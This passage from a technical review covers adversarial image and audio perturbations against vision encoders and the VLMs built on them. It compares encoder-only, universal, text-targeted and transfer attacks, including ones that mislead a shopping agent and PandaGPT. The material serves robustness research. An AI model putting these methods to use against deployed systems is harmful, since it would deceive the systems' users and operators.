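| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 115.5 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 119.2 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| Average | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 |

The drop at 4/255 is 94.5%. The attacked scores come from 500 random images and the clean scores from the full dataset, but sampling error couldn't explain a gap this large. The attack damaged question answering less.

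Other scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest that the model kept writing caption-like sentences but described the wrong things. SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relationships in two captions, fell by 87%, from 22.4 to 2.9. ROUGE-L, which is based on the words that two captions share in the same order, fell by only 46%, from 56.6 to 30.7.

Mei and colleagues also attacked MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, apparently through each model's own encoder. Both models condense the patch tokens into a smaller set of vectors before passing them to the language model, so attacking them is a practical test of the worry about compression. With a budget of 8/255, the paper's table shows CIDEr falling from 94.0 to 10.0 for MiniGPT-4 and from 139.2 to 40.4 for mPLUG-Owl2, but the text gives the attacked scores as 13.7 and 65.1. On either set of numbers the attack did serious damage, though mPLUG-Owl2 kept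 much more of its performance than the LLaVA models did at half the budget.

An attacker with all the weights can do somewhat better, but the attack takes longer to run. Mei and colleagues compared VEAttack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with two attacks that compute gradients through the entire model. They estimated the running times of the full-model attacks from a subset of the images.

| Attack | Weights required | CIDEr after attack | Hours for COCO |
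|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, a variant of PGD | Whole VLM | 13.1 | 25.5 |
| Ensemble of full-model attacks | Whole VLM | 3.1 | 41.9 |
| VEAttack, 4/255, 100 steps | Encoder | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| VEAttack, 8/255, 50 steps | Encoder | 5.5 | 5.3 |

The paper's headline eightfold saving comes from comparing the ensemble with the last row, where VEAttack has a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps. With 4/255 and 100 steps, the saving is about fivefold. VEAttack also did more damage than APGD, but the downstream weights are still useful, since the ensemble used them to reach a lower score than either version of VEAttack.

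In a more direct test, Mei and colleagues added the language model's internal values to VEAttack's objective. At 4/255, CIDEr on COCO hardly changed (7.1 to 7.3). On Flickr30k, a second captioning dataset, it fell from 6.3 to 5.4. The combined attack took 3.7 times as long.

Full-model attacks also tend to be specific to one task. When APGD was used to alter images to spoil answers to questions, captions of those images scored 58.5 on CIDEr, compared with 13.1 when the images were altered to spoil captions. VEAttack uses the same altered image for both tasks.

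Hu and colleagues obtained similar results for segmentation, the task of labelling every region of an image. They measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. They attacked two segmentation models, SAN and DeOP, through a public CLIP encoder of the same design as the models' own, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | SAN | DeOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 48.7 |
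| Using all of SAN's weights | 7.1 | 37.2 |
| Using all of DeOP's weights | 35.0 | 4.6 |
| Using only the public encoder | 6.1 | 5.7 |

Attacking the encoder alone did about as much damage as attacking the victim with all of its weights. It did far more damage than an attack computed on the other complete model, even though both models perform the same task. An attacker who optimises for one downstream model's errors can exploit peculiarities of that model.

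### Patch tokens and the class token

LLaVA's language model receives only the patch tokens, so an attack on the class token affects its input only indirectly. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, Mei and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr score from 115.5 to 43.6 by attacking the class token and to 10.8 by attacking the patch tokens. Attacking both reduced it to 22.0, presumably because part of the budget was used to change the class token, which the language model never receives.

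They offer a theoretical explanation as well. In each layer, a token keeps its previous value and adds a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. If the weights are roughly equal, each of N patches supplies only about 1/(N + 1) of the mixture for the class token. A change in the class token can then come mostly from the value it carried over, with little change in any patch. For a single layer, Mei and colleagues derive

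(total shift in patch tokens) / (shift in class token) ≤ (2s + s²) / √N

where s is the most that the layer's value matrix, which transforms each token before mixing, can stretch a vector. They take s to be close to 1, which makes the numerator about 3. With 256 patches the ratio is then at most 0.19. Their own measurement of s was 1.23, which makes the numerator almost 4 and the limit 0.25, so the conclusion still holds. The derivation also assumes nearly equal weights, which real encoders needn't have, and treats all earlier layers as if they preserved the size of a change. The captioning scores are better evidence.

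Attacking patch tokens can also work when the victim model uses the class token. CLIP uses whole-image embeddings to match images with captions, and in Mei and colleagues' test of this task, the correct caption no longer ranked first for 99.9% of the altered images.

### When a moved embedding leaves the answer unchanged

Proposition 1 measures a shift by its length, which is a poor guide to the damage. When Mei and colleagues changed VEAttack to maximise the Euclidean distance between clean and altered tokens, the CIDEr score at 4/255 was 39.6, compared with 7.1 for cosine similarity. They suggest that the Euclidean version concentrates its changes in a few dimensions to which the projector may barely respond. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap for SAN, which scored 34.3 when they maximised Euclidean distance and 6.1 when they turned each patch's vector away from its original direction.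 Some of the difference may arise because one objective is easier to optimise, but both studies suggest that direction matters more than distance.

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* shows two other ways an embedding can move without changing the downstream model's answer. In its plots of embeddings, a large perturbation sometimes moved an image only within its own class's region, so a classifier would still label it correctly. Other images crossed into another class's region, but fine-tuning then shifted the boundary between the classes, and the downstream model classified them correctly again. The paper's solution is to push altered images so far from all normal ones that a modest shift in the boundary makes no difference.

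This helped, but success still depended on the downstream task. The researchers made one perturbation for each of fourteen public encoders, using images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The perturbations fooled downstream classifiers on 57% to 94% of CIFAR-10 images, but on only 30% to 72% of images from STL-10, a similar dataset. The rate was lower on STL-10 for every encoder, possibly because the researchers had optimised the perturbations on CIFAR-10.

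## Where an attacker can move an embedding

An attacker who can compute an encoder's gradient can push an image's embedding away from its starting point, or pull it towards the embedding of another image, a text or a sound. They can do this for one image at a time, or look for a single perturbation that works on many. In the table below, f is the image encoder, x the clean image and e the embedding of a chosen text or sound. The perturbation δ has to stay within the budget ε in every case.

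| Aim | Objective | What the attacker needs besides the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Push away from the clean position | Minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ) | Nothing |
| Pull towards another image t | Maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(t) ) | A picture of the target |
| Pull towards a text or sound | Maximise cos( f(x + δ), e ) | A text or sound encoder that shares the same space |
| Any of these for many images | Average of the objective over x₁ to xₙ, with one δ | A collection of images |

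Pushing an embedding away from the clean image's embedding doesn't let the attacker choose where it ends up. The attack also has to start from a small random change to the image. The clean image's similarity to itself is exactly 1, the maximum, so the gradient there is zero.

An attacker can always reach an image target in principle, because the encoder outputs f(t) when it receives t, but a small perturbation may not get close. A text target may be unreachable, since there may be no image whose embedding equals e. However, text lets the attacker describe something for which no picture exists. The victim system doesn't have to accept text. Zhang, Jha and colleagues give the example of an accessibility tool that takes images and produces spoken descriptions, which an attacker could mislead with an image aligned to a sentence.

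### Text targets on ImageBind and AudioCLIP

Zhang, Jha and colleagues ran this attack using the weights of both encoders. They assigned a random label to each of 100 ImageNet photographs, then moved the photograph's embedding towards that of the sentence "A photo of a" followed by the label. The table shows the average similarity between image and sentence, and how often a nearest-label classifier chose the assigned label.

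| Image and label | ImageBind similarity | ImageBind label chosen | AudioCLIP similarity | AudioCLIP label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph, true label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Clean photograph, random label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Altered by up to 1/255, random label | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Altered by up to 4/255, random label | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Altered by up to 16/255, random label | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

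Changing each colour value by one step was enough to make an image match a false label about twice as closely as a clean image matches its correct label. The classifiers then chose the attacker's label for the altered images more often than they chose the correct label for clean ones.

The attack also worked on sound. In a retrieval test, the system returned the caption whose embedding was closest to that of a recording. ImageBind's training included no pairs of sounds and texts, so it links the two only through images. Clean recordings had an average similarity of 0.21 to their own captions, and the system returned the right caption 13% of the time. With a budget of 0.05, altered recordings had an average similarity of 0.86 to the attacker's caption, and the system returned that caption 99% of the time. Against AudioCLIP, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with a budget of 0.005. The two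 budgets aren't comparable, because ImageBind takes a spectrogram, which records how loud each frequency is over time, while AudioCLIP takes the raw waveform.

To test image generation, Zhang, Jha and colleagues passed ImageBind embeddings to the generator BindDiffusion and had a separate classifier label the resulting pictures. With a budget of 16/255, the target was the top label for 64% of these pictures and among the top five for 92%. When the pictures were generated from clean photographs, the photograph's own label was the top label for 42% and among the top five for 64%. These clean figures are puzzling because the researchers say they used only photographs from which the generator produced a correctly classified picture, which should make both figures 100%.

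When the same classifier was run directly on the altered photographs, it never predicted the target. It gave the original label to 77% of them, compared with 85% of the clean ones. The perturbation therefore misled the generator through ImageBind's embedding and had little effect on a classifier with other weights.

The text-generation test used PandaGPT, a language model that accepts ImageBind embeddings. The researchers aligned thermal images of street scenes with the text "A criminal with a gun", asked PandaGPT what was in each image, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answer described anything unsafe. The paper reports a success rate of 64% in its text and 68% in its table. The table is more likely to be right, since its shares of safe and unsafe answers add up to 100%, and the 64% may have been repeated by mistake from the image-generation result. The difference matters little, because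 with 100 images the sampling error is about nine points either way. The loose criterion is a bigger problem, because an answer about any danger would count as a success, although none of the answers about clean images did.

### How an altered image can outscore a true photograph

A photograph and its correct label can have a similarity of only 0.29 because contrastive training does little to push it higher. Adding the same constant to all of an image's similarities doesn't change CLIP's loss, because the constant cancels out of the fraction. The loss is the same whether the true caption is at 0.3 and every other caption at 0.1, or the true caption is at 0.9 and every other caption at 0.7.

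The lead over the rivals is what counts, and a small lead goes a long way. CLIP's temperature τ ended at 1/100, so a lead of 0.2 becomes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the true caption leads all 32,767 rivals in a batch by 0.2, the loss for that image is

log(1 + 32,767 × e⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.00007

Training then has almost nothing left to improve. The attacker's objective, by contrast, rewards similarity itself and keeps pushing it up.

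Photograph embeddings also start far from text embeddings. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP places images and text in completely separate regions, which they called the modality gap. They scaled the embeddings of 5,000 photographs and their captions to length 1, and found that the average photograph embedding and the average caption embedding were 0.82 apart, out of a possible 2.

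Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between image and text embeddings. Liang and colleagues showed that even an encoder with random weights puts all its outputs in a narrow cone, and that different random weights give different cones. Image and text embeddings therefore start apart, and Liang and colleagues argued that contrastive training keeps them apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that the loss rose when Liang's group shifted the two sets of embeddings towards each other. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) disputes this account, because the gap emerged even when training started without one. It attributes the gap to captions that leave out much of what images show. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched training pairs and too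 little training.

An attacker only needs the gap to exist. Ordinary photographs all have embeddings in the image region, so none comes very close to the embedding of a caption. An altered image's embedding can leave that region. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, while an embedding in the smaller CLIP models has 512 numbers, so the attacker can adjust almost 300 values for each number they want to control. At a similarity of 0.96, the altered image's embedding is only about 0.3 from that of its target text.

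### Why generation needs a closer match

At a similarity of 0.26, the query-based attack on ImageBind described earlier fooled a nearest-label classifier but not an image generator. To fool the classifier, the target only had to score slightly higher than the other labels, and the attack's objective took those labels into account. With the encoder's weights, Zhang, Jha and colleagues reached a similarity of 0.96, and the generator produced the target for 64% of images.

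A generator builds its picture from the whole embedding, including the parts unrelated to the target text. If a photograph of a dog is altered just enough for its embedding to reach a similarity of 0.26 to "cat", much of that embedding may still describe the dog. A real photograph of a cat has a similarity of only about 0.29 to its label, but the rest of its embedding also comes from a cat. This would explain why clean photographs gave correctly labelled pictures 42% of the time at 0.29, while altered ones gave none at 0.26. Similarity to a text is therefore a poor predictor of what a generator will produce from an embedding, unless the similarity is very high.

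### Image targets transfer better than text targets

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared text and image embeddings as targets. They paired ImageNet photographs with random captions and altered each photograph by up to 8/255. One version of the attack pulled the photograph's embedding towards the caption's text embedding. The other used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to draw the caption, and pulled the photograph's embedding towards that of the drawing.

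On the CLIP model that Zhao and colleagues attacked, the text target produced a much higher average similarity than the image target (0.570, as reported earlier, against 0.302). The image target did better when they gave the altered photographs to complete VLMs and asked what the images contained. They measured success by the similarity between the VLM's answer and the target caption, averaged over five CLIP text encoders.

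| VLM | Clean image | Text target | Image target |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

Unrelated sentences score about 0.4 on this measure, so both attacks essentially failed on LLaVA and Img2Prompt. On MiniGPT-4, the image target raised the score four times as much as the text target did. Zhao and colleagues also tested BLIP and BLIP-2, but the paper gives identical text-target scores for the two models under all five encoders, which suggests a copying error.

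The authors put the weaker result down to "overfitting" to the similarity between image and text. The modality gap offers a more specific explanation. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, of which the first only separates images from texts and the other two describe content:

- photograph of a dog: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- photograph of a cat: (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- caption about a cat: (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

The cat photograph and the cat caption have a similarity of −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28. An attacker who changes only the first coordinate of the dog photograph gets (−0.6, 0.8, 0), whose similarity to the cat caption is 0.36. The altered dog photograph matches the caption better than the cat photograph does, although its content is still entirely dog. If the target is the cat photograph instead, the first coordinate already matches, so the attacker has to change the content to get closer.

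Real embeddings are less tidy, but *Two Effects, One Trigger* reports that only a few dimensions drive the gap between image and text embeddings. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding accounts for most of the gap, though not all. An attack on a text target can use part of its perturbation budget to cross this gap, which may have little effect on a VLM whose projector has only received image embeddings. Each encoder also has its own cones, so the direction that crosses the gap in one encoder may be useless in another.

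Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't cover every case. BindDiffusion did well with images whose embeddings had been moved almost all the way to a text's embedding. But it is designed to accept embeddings of texts and sounds as well as images, so embeddings outside the image region may cause it less trouble.

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation takes more work to find, but the attacker can then add it to any image without further computation. A linear encoder shows why one might exist. Since f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ), the same δ shifts every embedding by the same vector. If that shift is large compared with the distances between the embeddings, they all land in the same region, far from where they started.

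*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* presents AdvEncoder, an attack that trains a small network to generate one perturbation. The loss has three terms. The first reverses contrastive training by making each altered image less similar to its own original than to other images. The second rewards changes to fine texture, on the theory that image models rely heavily on it. The third keeps the perturbation small. In the paper's plots, the altered images gather in a single cluster.

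The experiments covered 14 training methods, each with encoders trained on two datasets, and eight combinations of attack data and downstream task. With a budget of 10/255, the average success rate over these 224 cases was about 76%. With a visible patch covering 3% of the image, in the bottom right corner, it was about 91%. On tasks with ten classes, many of the patch success rates were close to 90%, as one would expect if the classifier gave every altered image the same label, which would be correct for about a tenth of them.

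AdvEncoder beat the best earlier universal attack on each of the six encoders used for comparison, by 2 to 15 percentage points. It used only the encoder, whereas the earlier attacks also had access to the encoder's original classification layer. AdvEncoder also damaged image search, cutting retrieval accuracy on STL-10 from 63–81% to 22–25%.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for perturbations that would also work on encoders the attacker doesn't have. They averaged the push-away objective over up to 64 public CLIP encoders, with a budget of 12/255, and tested the result on nine others. Computing gradients through every encoder at every step would be slow, so the attack uses only a few per step. It favours encoders that the current perturbation fools least and gives a bonus to those rarely used so far. With a pool of 16 encoders, using one per step took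 0.3 GPU-days and using all 16 took 8.0, with comparable success.

Their success rate is the share of its original score that the victim model loses, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% is a 75% success rate. The captioning columns show the same measure for CIDEr scores on COCO.

| Encoders in the pool | Classification, nine unseen encoders | Captioning, LLaVA | Captioning, BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
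| 1 | 48.4% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 21.0% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 24.2% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 29.6% | 64.1% |

The best earlier method reached 51.6% on the classification tests, slightly more than X-Transfer with a single encoder, so most of the improvement comes from using more encoders. How they are chosen matters much less, since picking at random from the pool of 16 still gave 66.9%.

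An attack is weaker when a single perturbation has to work on every image and on an encoder that wasn't used to compute it. With the largest pool, LLaVA lost about 30% of its captioning score. When Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA's own encoder and computed a separate perturbation for each image, LLaVA lost 94% with a third of the budget.

These perturbations are untargeted, but they often push many images towards the same label. Huang and colleagues added one of them to every image in several datasets and classified the results with a CLIP encoder from OpenAI. The encoder labelled 99% of the images in CIFAR-100 as rays, 88% of those in CIFAR-10 as ships, and 31% of those in a dataset of scenes as cheese factories. The labels for ImageNet images varied more, and the most common, "jay", accounted for only 18%.

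### Choosing the target for many images

Huang and colleagues also made universal perturbations that move image embeddings towards the embedding of a target sentence. They used ten target sentences, added each to a classifier's list of labels, and counted a success when the classifier chose it. With 64 encoders in the pool, the average success rate across eight datasets was 80.4%. It was almost 100% on CIFAR-10, which has ten other labels, and 57.2% on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

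Captions were harder to control. Huang and colleagues compared the VLMs' captions with the target sentence using BLEU-4, which measures shared sequences of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 100. The four VLMs averaged about 11 to 18. These scores don't support the paper's claim that the responses "closely match" the target, although BLEU-4 penalises paraphrase, so some captions may have had the right meaning in other words. The targeted perturbations still degraded the captions. On COCO, they did more damage than the untargeted ones to three of the four VLMs, including LLaVA, whose score fell by 46% with targeted perturbations and 30% with untargeted ones.

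*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* takes another route to the same goal. The attacker picks one picture, the "threat image", and trains a network that takes any photograph and outputs a perturbation made for it. Training minimises a weighted sum of two distances:

α ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖ + ‖δ‖

Here t is the threat image and α sets how much a close match matters compared with a small change. The perturbation differs from image to image, so it isn't universal, but once the network is trained, the attacker can perturb a new photograph without running another optimisation.

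The paper reports how often a downstream classifier gave an altered photograph the same label as the threat image. Across ten encoders and nine combinations of attack data and downstream data, the average was about 92%. The weakest combination averaged 61%, with individual encoders ranging from 21% to 98%. The attack also worked on a CLIP encoder, where averages for the three downstream datasets ran from 89% to almost 100%. The paper gives no numerical value for ε, so these rates can't be compared directly with those of attacks at 8/255. Its claim to be the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders is wrong, since both Wang and colleagues and Zhang, Jha and colleagues had published targeted attacks years earlier.

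Replacing the network with one shared perturbation reduced average success on the three downstream datasets from almost 100% to 35%, 76% and 9%. The paper concludes that a targeted attack needs a perturbation made for each image. Huang and colleagues' result of 80.4% suggests that this conclusion is too strong, although they used a different test and possibly a different budget. The results for shared perturbations also varied between encoders, from 0.2% to 99.9% on STL-10 alone, so the optimisation may have failed in some cases.

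When the attack used cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance, it succeeded on 100% of images for some encoders and 0% for others. Mei and colleagues, however, had found cosine similarity far more effective for pushing embeddings away. One possible reason for the difference is that cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length. An attacker can also ignore length when pushing an embedding away, but a downstream classifier may respond to it, so an embedding that points in the target's direction can still receive another label.

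## How a perturbation carries over to a different encoder

In the surrogate-encoder setting, the attack's objective contains nothing about the victim, so there is no obvious reason for the finished image to affect the victim's encoder, and often it doesn't. A targeted perturbation computed on one encoder tends to work on closely related encoders and few others.

### Related and unrelated encoders

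Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested this with four encoders. ImageBind's image encoder started from a version of CLIP built on a Vision Transformer (ViT). AudioCLIP's started from a version built on ResNet-50, an older type of network that scans the image with small filters. The other two were OpenCLIP encoders, one of each design. The researchers altered photographs by up to 16/255 so that one encoder would match them to a random wrong label, then checked how often the other encoders chose the same label.

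| Optimised against | ImageBind (ViT) | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP (ResNet) | OpenCLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP encoders | 100% | 100% (surrogate) | 90% | 100% (surrogate) |

The paper concludes that the images transfer well within an architecture but not across architectures. However, the encoders here that share an architecture also have a common origin. ImageBind places all its inputs in the embedding space of the ViT version of CLIP, so the tests that gave 100% rates may be close to the shared-encoder setting.

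AudioCLIP shows that a shared design is not enough for an attack to transfer. The version in the table is partly trained, provided for compatibility with CLIP and probably still close to it. The altered images failed on the finished version, which has the same design but whose weights had presumably moved further from CLIP's. But results from one model can't show how much fine-tuning it takes to break an attack.

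The ensemble in the last row contains a relative of each target, so its results show that one perturbation can work on two groups of encoders at once, but not that it would work on a third. Direct transfer to Amazon's Titan almost always failed. The early ensemble attack on classifiers by Liu, Chen and colleagues is better evidence of transfer to a new model, because they tested it on a network they had left out of the ensemble.

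Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, compared ten encoders using 1,000 images. Six were CLIP encoders, three were versions of DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, and one came from the VLM BLIP-2. The scores appear to be cosine similarities between the altered image and the target image under the second encoder. Averaging them by family, and leaving out BLIP-2, gives:

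| Optimised against | Average score on other CLIP encoders | Average score on other DINOv2 encoders |
|---|---|---|
| A CLIP encoder | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| A DINOv2 encoder | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because encoders differ in how similar they make unrelated images. In both columns, a surrogate from the target's own family did better than one from a different family, but the gap was much wider for DINOv2 targets.

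Zhao, Li and colleagues say that transfer is hardest between encoders with different patch sizes. Their results support this for 32-pixel patches. On OpenAI's CLIP encoder with that patch size, the other 32-pixel encoder scored 0.58 and no other surrogate scored above 0.39. The gap was much smaller on OpenAI's 16-pixel encoder, where the other 16-pixel encoder scored 0.57 and surrogates with 14-pixel and 32-pixel patches reached 0.55.

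In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) ran a small test on other encoders used in VLMs. Their attack alters the picture of an expensive product so that a shopping agent told to buy the cheapest item picks the expensive one. With a budget of 8/255, it succeeded in 52% of cases on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. Their figure for CLIP, 82%, is a reference value equal to the rate when they had full access to one of the agents, so it doesn't measure transfer. Qian and Kang call the test preliminary and warn that it isn't a definitive comparison of encoders.

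These rates are far above the 0 to 1% between ViT and ResNet encoders, but the two tests aren't comparable. Each shopping scenario had only two products, so the attack had to reverse a choice between two items rather than make an encoder prefer one label to all the others. Qian and Kang also optimised against two complete VLMs, using the language models' answers as well as the image embeddings.

### Features that different models learn

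One explanation for transfer is that models trained on similar data learn to rely on the same fragile patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this precise for a classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature. It could measure how furry something looks, for example. A feature is useful if

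E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose dogs have the label y = +1 and cats y = −1, and a feature f gives +1 for 80% of dogs and −1 for the rest, with the reverse for cats. The average of y · f(x) is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the perturbation budget lets an attacker shift f by 0.1, the average falls to 0.5, which is still positive, so the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift f by 2, the average falls to −1.4, so the feature is fragile and now predicts the wrong class on average. Ordinary training rewards features only for predicting the label, so a classifier will rely on fragile features as readily as on robust ones. A perturbation that reverses a fragile feature should therefore affect every model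 that uses it.

To show that fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary classifier gave it a randomly chosen label. They then trained a new network on the altered images with those labels. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing.

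In a stricter version, each new label depended on the old one, so all dogs might be relabeled "cat". Learning from the visible content of the images now led to wrong answers, but the network still classified 43.7% of the clean test images correctly. Gabriel Goh had shown that a network could gain a little accuracy in the random version from traces of robust features. The stricter version addresses this objection because relying on those features would lead to wrong answers.

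Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images after normal training. Five designs are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that transfer depends on how far two models use the same fragile features.

Not every adversarial image fits this account. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one model but don't transfer, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful about clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that fragile features are one source of vulnerability. An attacker who optimises against a single encoder can't tell which kind of perturbation they have found.

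The account also needs refining to explain the 0 to 1% transfer between CLIP's ViT and ResNet versions. The two designs may learn different fragile features from similar data, or they may share enough of these features to move an embedding, but not enough to move it to a chosen label. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features are entangled with robust ones, and so are less strange than they look. The paper uses this relationship to make targeted images that transfer well.

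### Gradients that point the same way

Shared features don't tell an attacker how much of a perturbation's effect will survive the move to another model. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an estimate. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the image, and ĝ the surrogate's. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss rises by approximately δ · g. If the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to ε, the best choice on the surrogate is a step of length ε along ĝ, which raises the victim's loss by

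ε ‖g‖ cos(ĝ, g)

An attacker with the victim's gradient would raise the loss by ε‖g‖. The cosine between the two gradients is therefore the fraction of that increase that the transfer attack achieves. If ĝ = (3, 4), g = (4, 3) and ε = 1, an attack using the victim's gradient raises the loss by 5 and the transfer attack raises it by 4.8.

Most attacks in this field limit the change to each colour value, so the best perturbation follows the signs of ĝ. The surviving share is then

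Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ) gᵢ / Σᵢ |gᵢ|

If the signs agree on colour values that account for 60% of the victim's total gradient and disagree on the other 40%, the attack keeps 60 − 40 = 20% of its effect.

A small share could be enough when the budget is large. With ImageBind's weights, Zhang, Jha and colleagues succeeded on 93% of images with a budget of 1/255. If the estimate held, a transfer attack with a budget of 16/255 would need a share of one sixteenth to match that. The images they made with ResNet surrogates succeeded 0% of the time, so either the share was smaller than that or the estimate fails at this size. The estimate may well fail, because PGD takes many steps, and later steps follow gradients at points far from the original image, where the two encoders' gradients may be less similar.

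Demontis and colleagues tested their estimate on much simpler models. They trained surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten digits to tell 8s from 9s, using small neural networks and several older types of classifier. When the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the victim's, the two models produced more similar perturbations, and the surrogate attack came closer to doing as much damage as an attack with full access to the victim. They found the same pattern in a test on Android malware.

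A victim with a small gradient is harder to attack with any surrogate, however closely the two match, because the gradient's size, ‖g‖, multiplies the attack's effect. Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler surrogates, trained under stronger constraints, usually transferred better. A complex surrogate's loss has many local peaks that change when it is retrained on different data, and an attack that climbs one of them may not affect the victim. The constrained surrogates did about as well with only a fifth of the training data.

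Gradients can't explain every successful transfer, because some victim models don't have them. Random forests sort images through a series of yes-or-no tests, yet small changes to images of digits, computed on other classifiers, still fooled them. In one tree, the decision depended on whether a single pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised it from 0 to 0.028.

The main limitation for an attacker is that computing the cosine requires the victim's gradient, which they don't have. They can measure how closely their surrogates' gradients align with one another and hope that the victim's gradient aligns with them too.

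### Similar representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to expect different encoders to represent images similarly. It argues that models are converging on a common representation of the world as they grow larger and learn more tasks. To compare two encoders, Huh, Cheung and colleagues list each image's nearest neighbours under both and measure how much the lists overlap. If each list has ten images and four appear in both, the score is 0.4. Among 78 vision models with different designs, data and training objectives, the neighbour lists overlapped more between models that did better on a range of tasks.

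If this continues, an attacker's public surrogates will come to resemble the unknown encoders they stand in for. In a parallel with AudioCLIP, CLIP agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but the agreement fell after CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet classification. Specialising a model can apparently undo some of the similarity that general training produced.

However, an attack can fail to transfer even if two encoders agree on ordinary images. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in ordinary photographs, and one encoder reads only the first pixel while another reads only the second. The encoders give identical outputs for every photograph, so their similarity score is perfect. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, so an attack on one has no effect on the other. Nearest-neighbour scores don't measure this difference because they compare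 encoders only on natural images, and adversarial inputs depend on how encoders respond to changes that don't occur in those images.

Some of the measured similarity may also come from the models' design rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 for representations with the same geometry. Models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so training had made them less alike. This may not hold for image encoders. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that such scores can be high because of spurious correlation rather than shared representation, and cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) as a technical challenge to that hypothesis.

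Of the three explanations, aligned gradients come closest to explaining transfer directly, because gradients describe how an encoder responds to a perturbation. Shared features would explain why the gradients align. Similar representations make alignment more plausible but can't establish it.

### Why averaging helps

An attacker who can't measure the victim's gradient can still try to keep the part of the surrogate's gradient that is most likely to carry over. Zhao, Li and colleagues do this with several views of the altered image, each a different crop. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, treats the gradient from view k as

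gₖ = μ + ξₖ

where μ is the average over all possible views and ξₖ is peculiar to that one. Averaging K gradients leaves μ unchanged, while the peculiar parts point in different directions and partly cancel. If a single view has variance σ², meaning the average squared length of ξₖ, the paper gives the bound

Var(average of K views) ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρ̄ σ²

Here ρ̄ is the average correlation between the peculiar parts of two views. With 10 views and no correlation, the variance falls to 0.1 of its single-view value. With a correlation of 0.05, it falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. With 100 views it would still be 0.0595, and adding more views could not bring the bound below 0.05.

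The proof of the bound expands the squared length of the averaged peculiar part into K² inner products and divides their sum by K². K of these products pair a view with itself and average σ². The other K(K − 1) pair different views, and the proof limits their average to ρ̄σ². The paper defines ρ̄ as an average cosine, so this step isn't valid in general, because longer peculiar parts could be better aligned than shorter ones. The step holds exactly if ρ̄ is the average inner product between different views divided by σ². When an attack draws its crops independently, that average inner product is zero and the variance is σ²/K.

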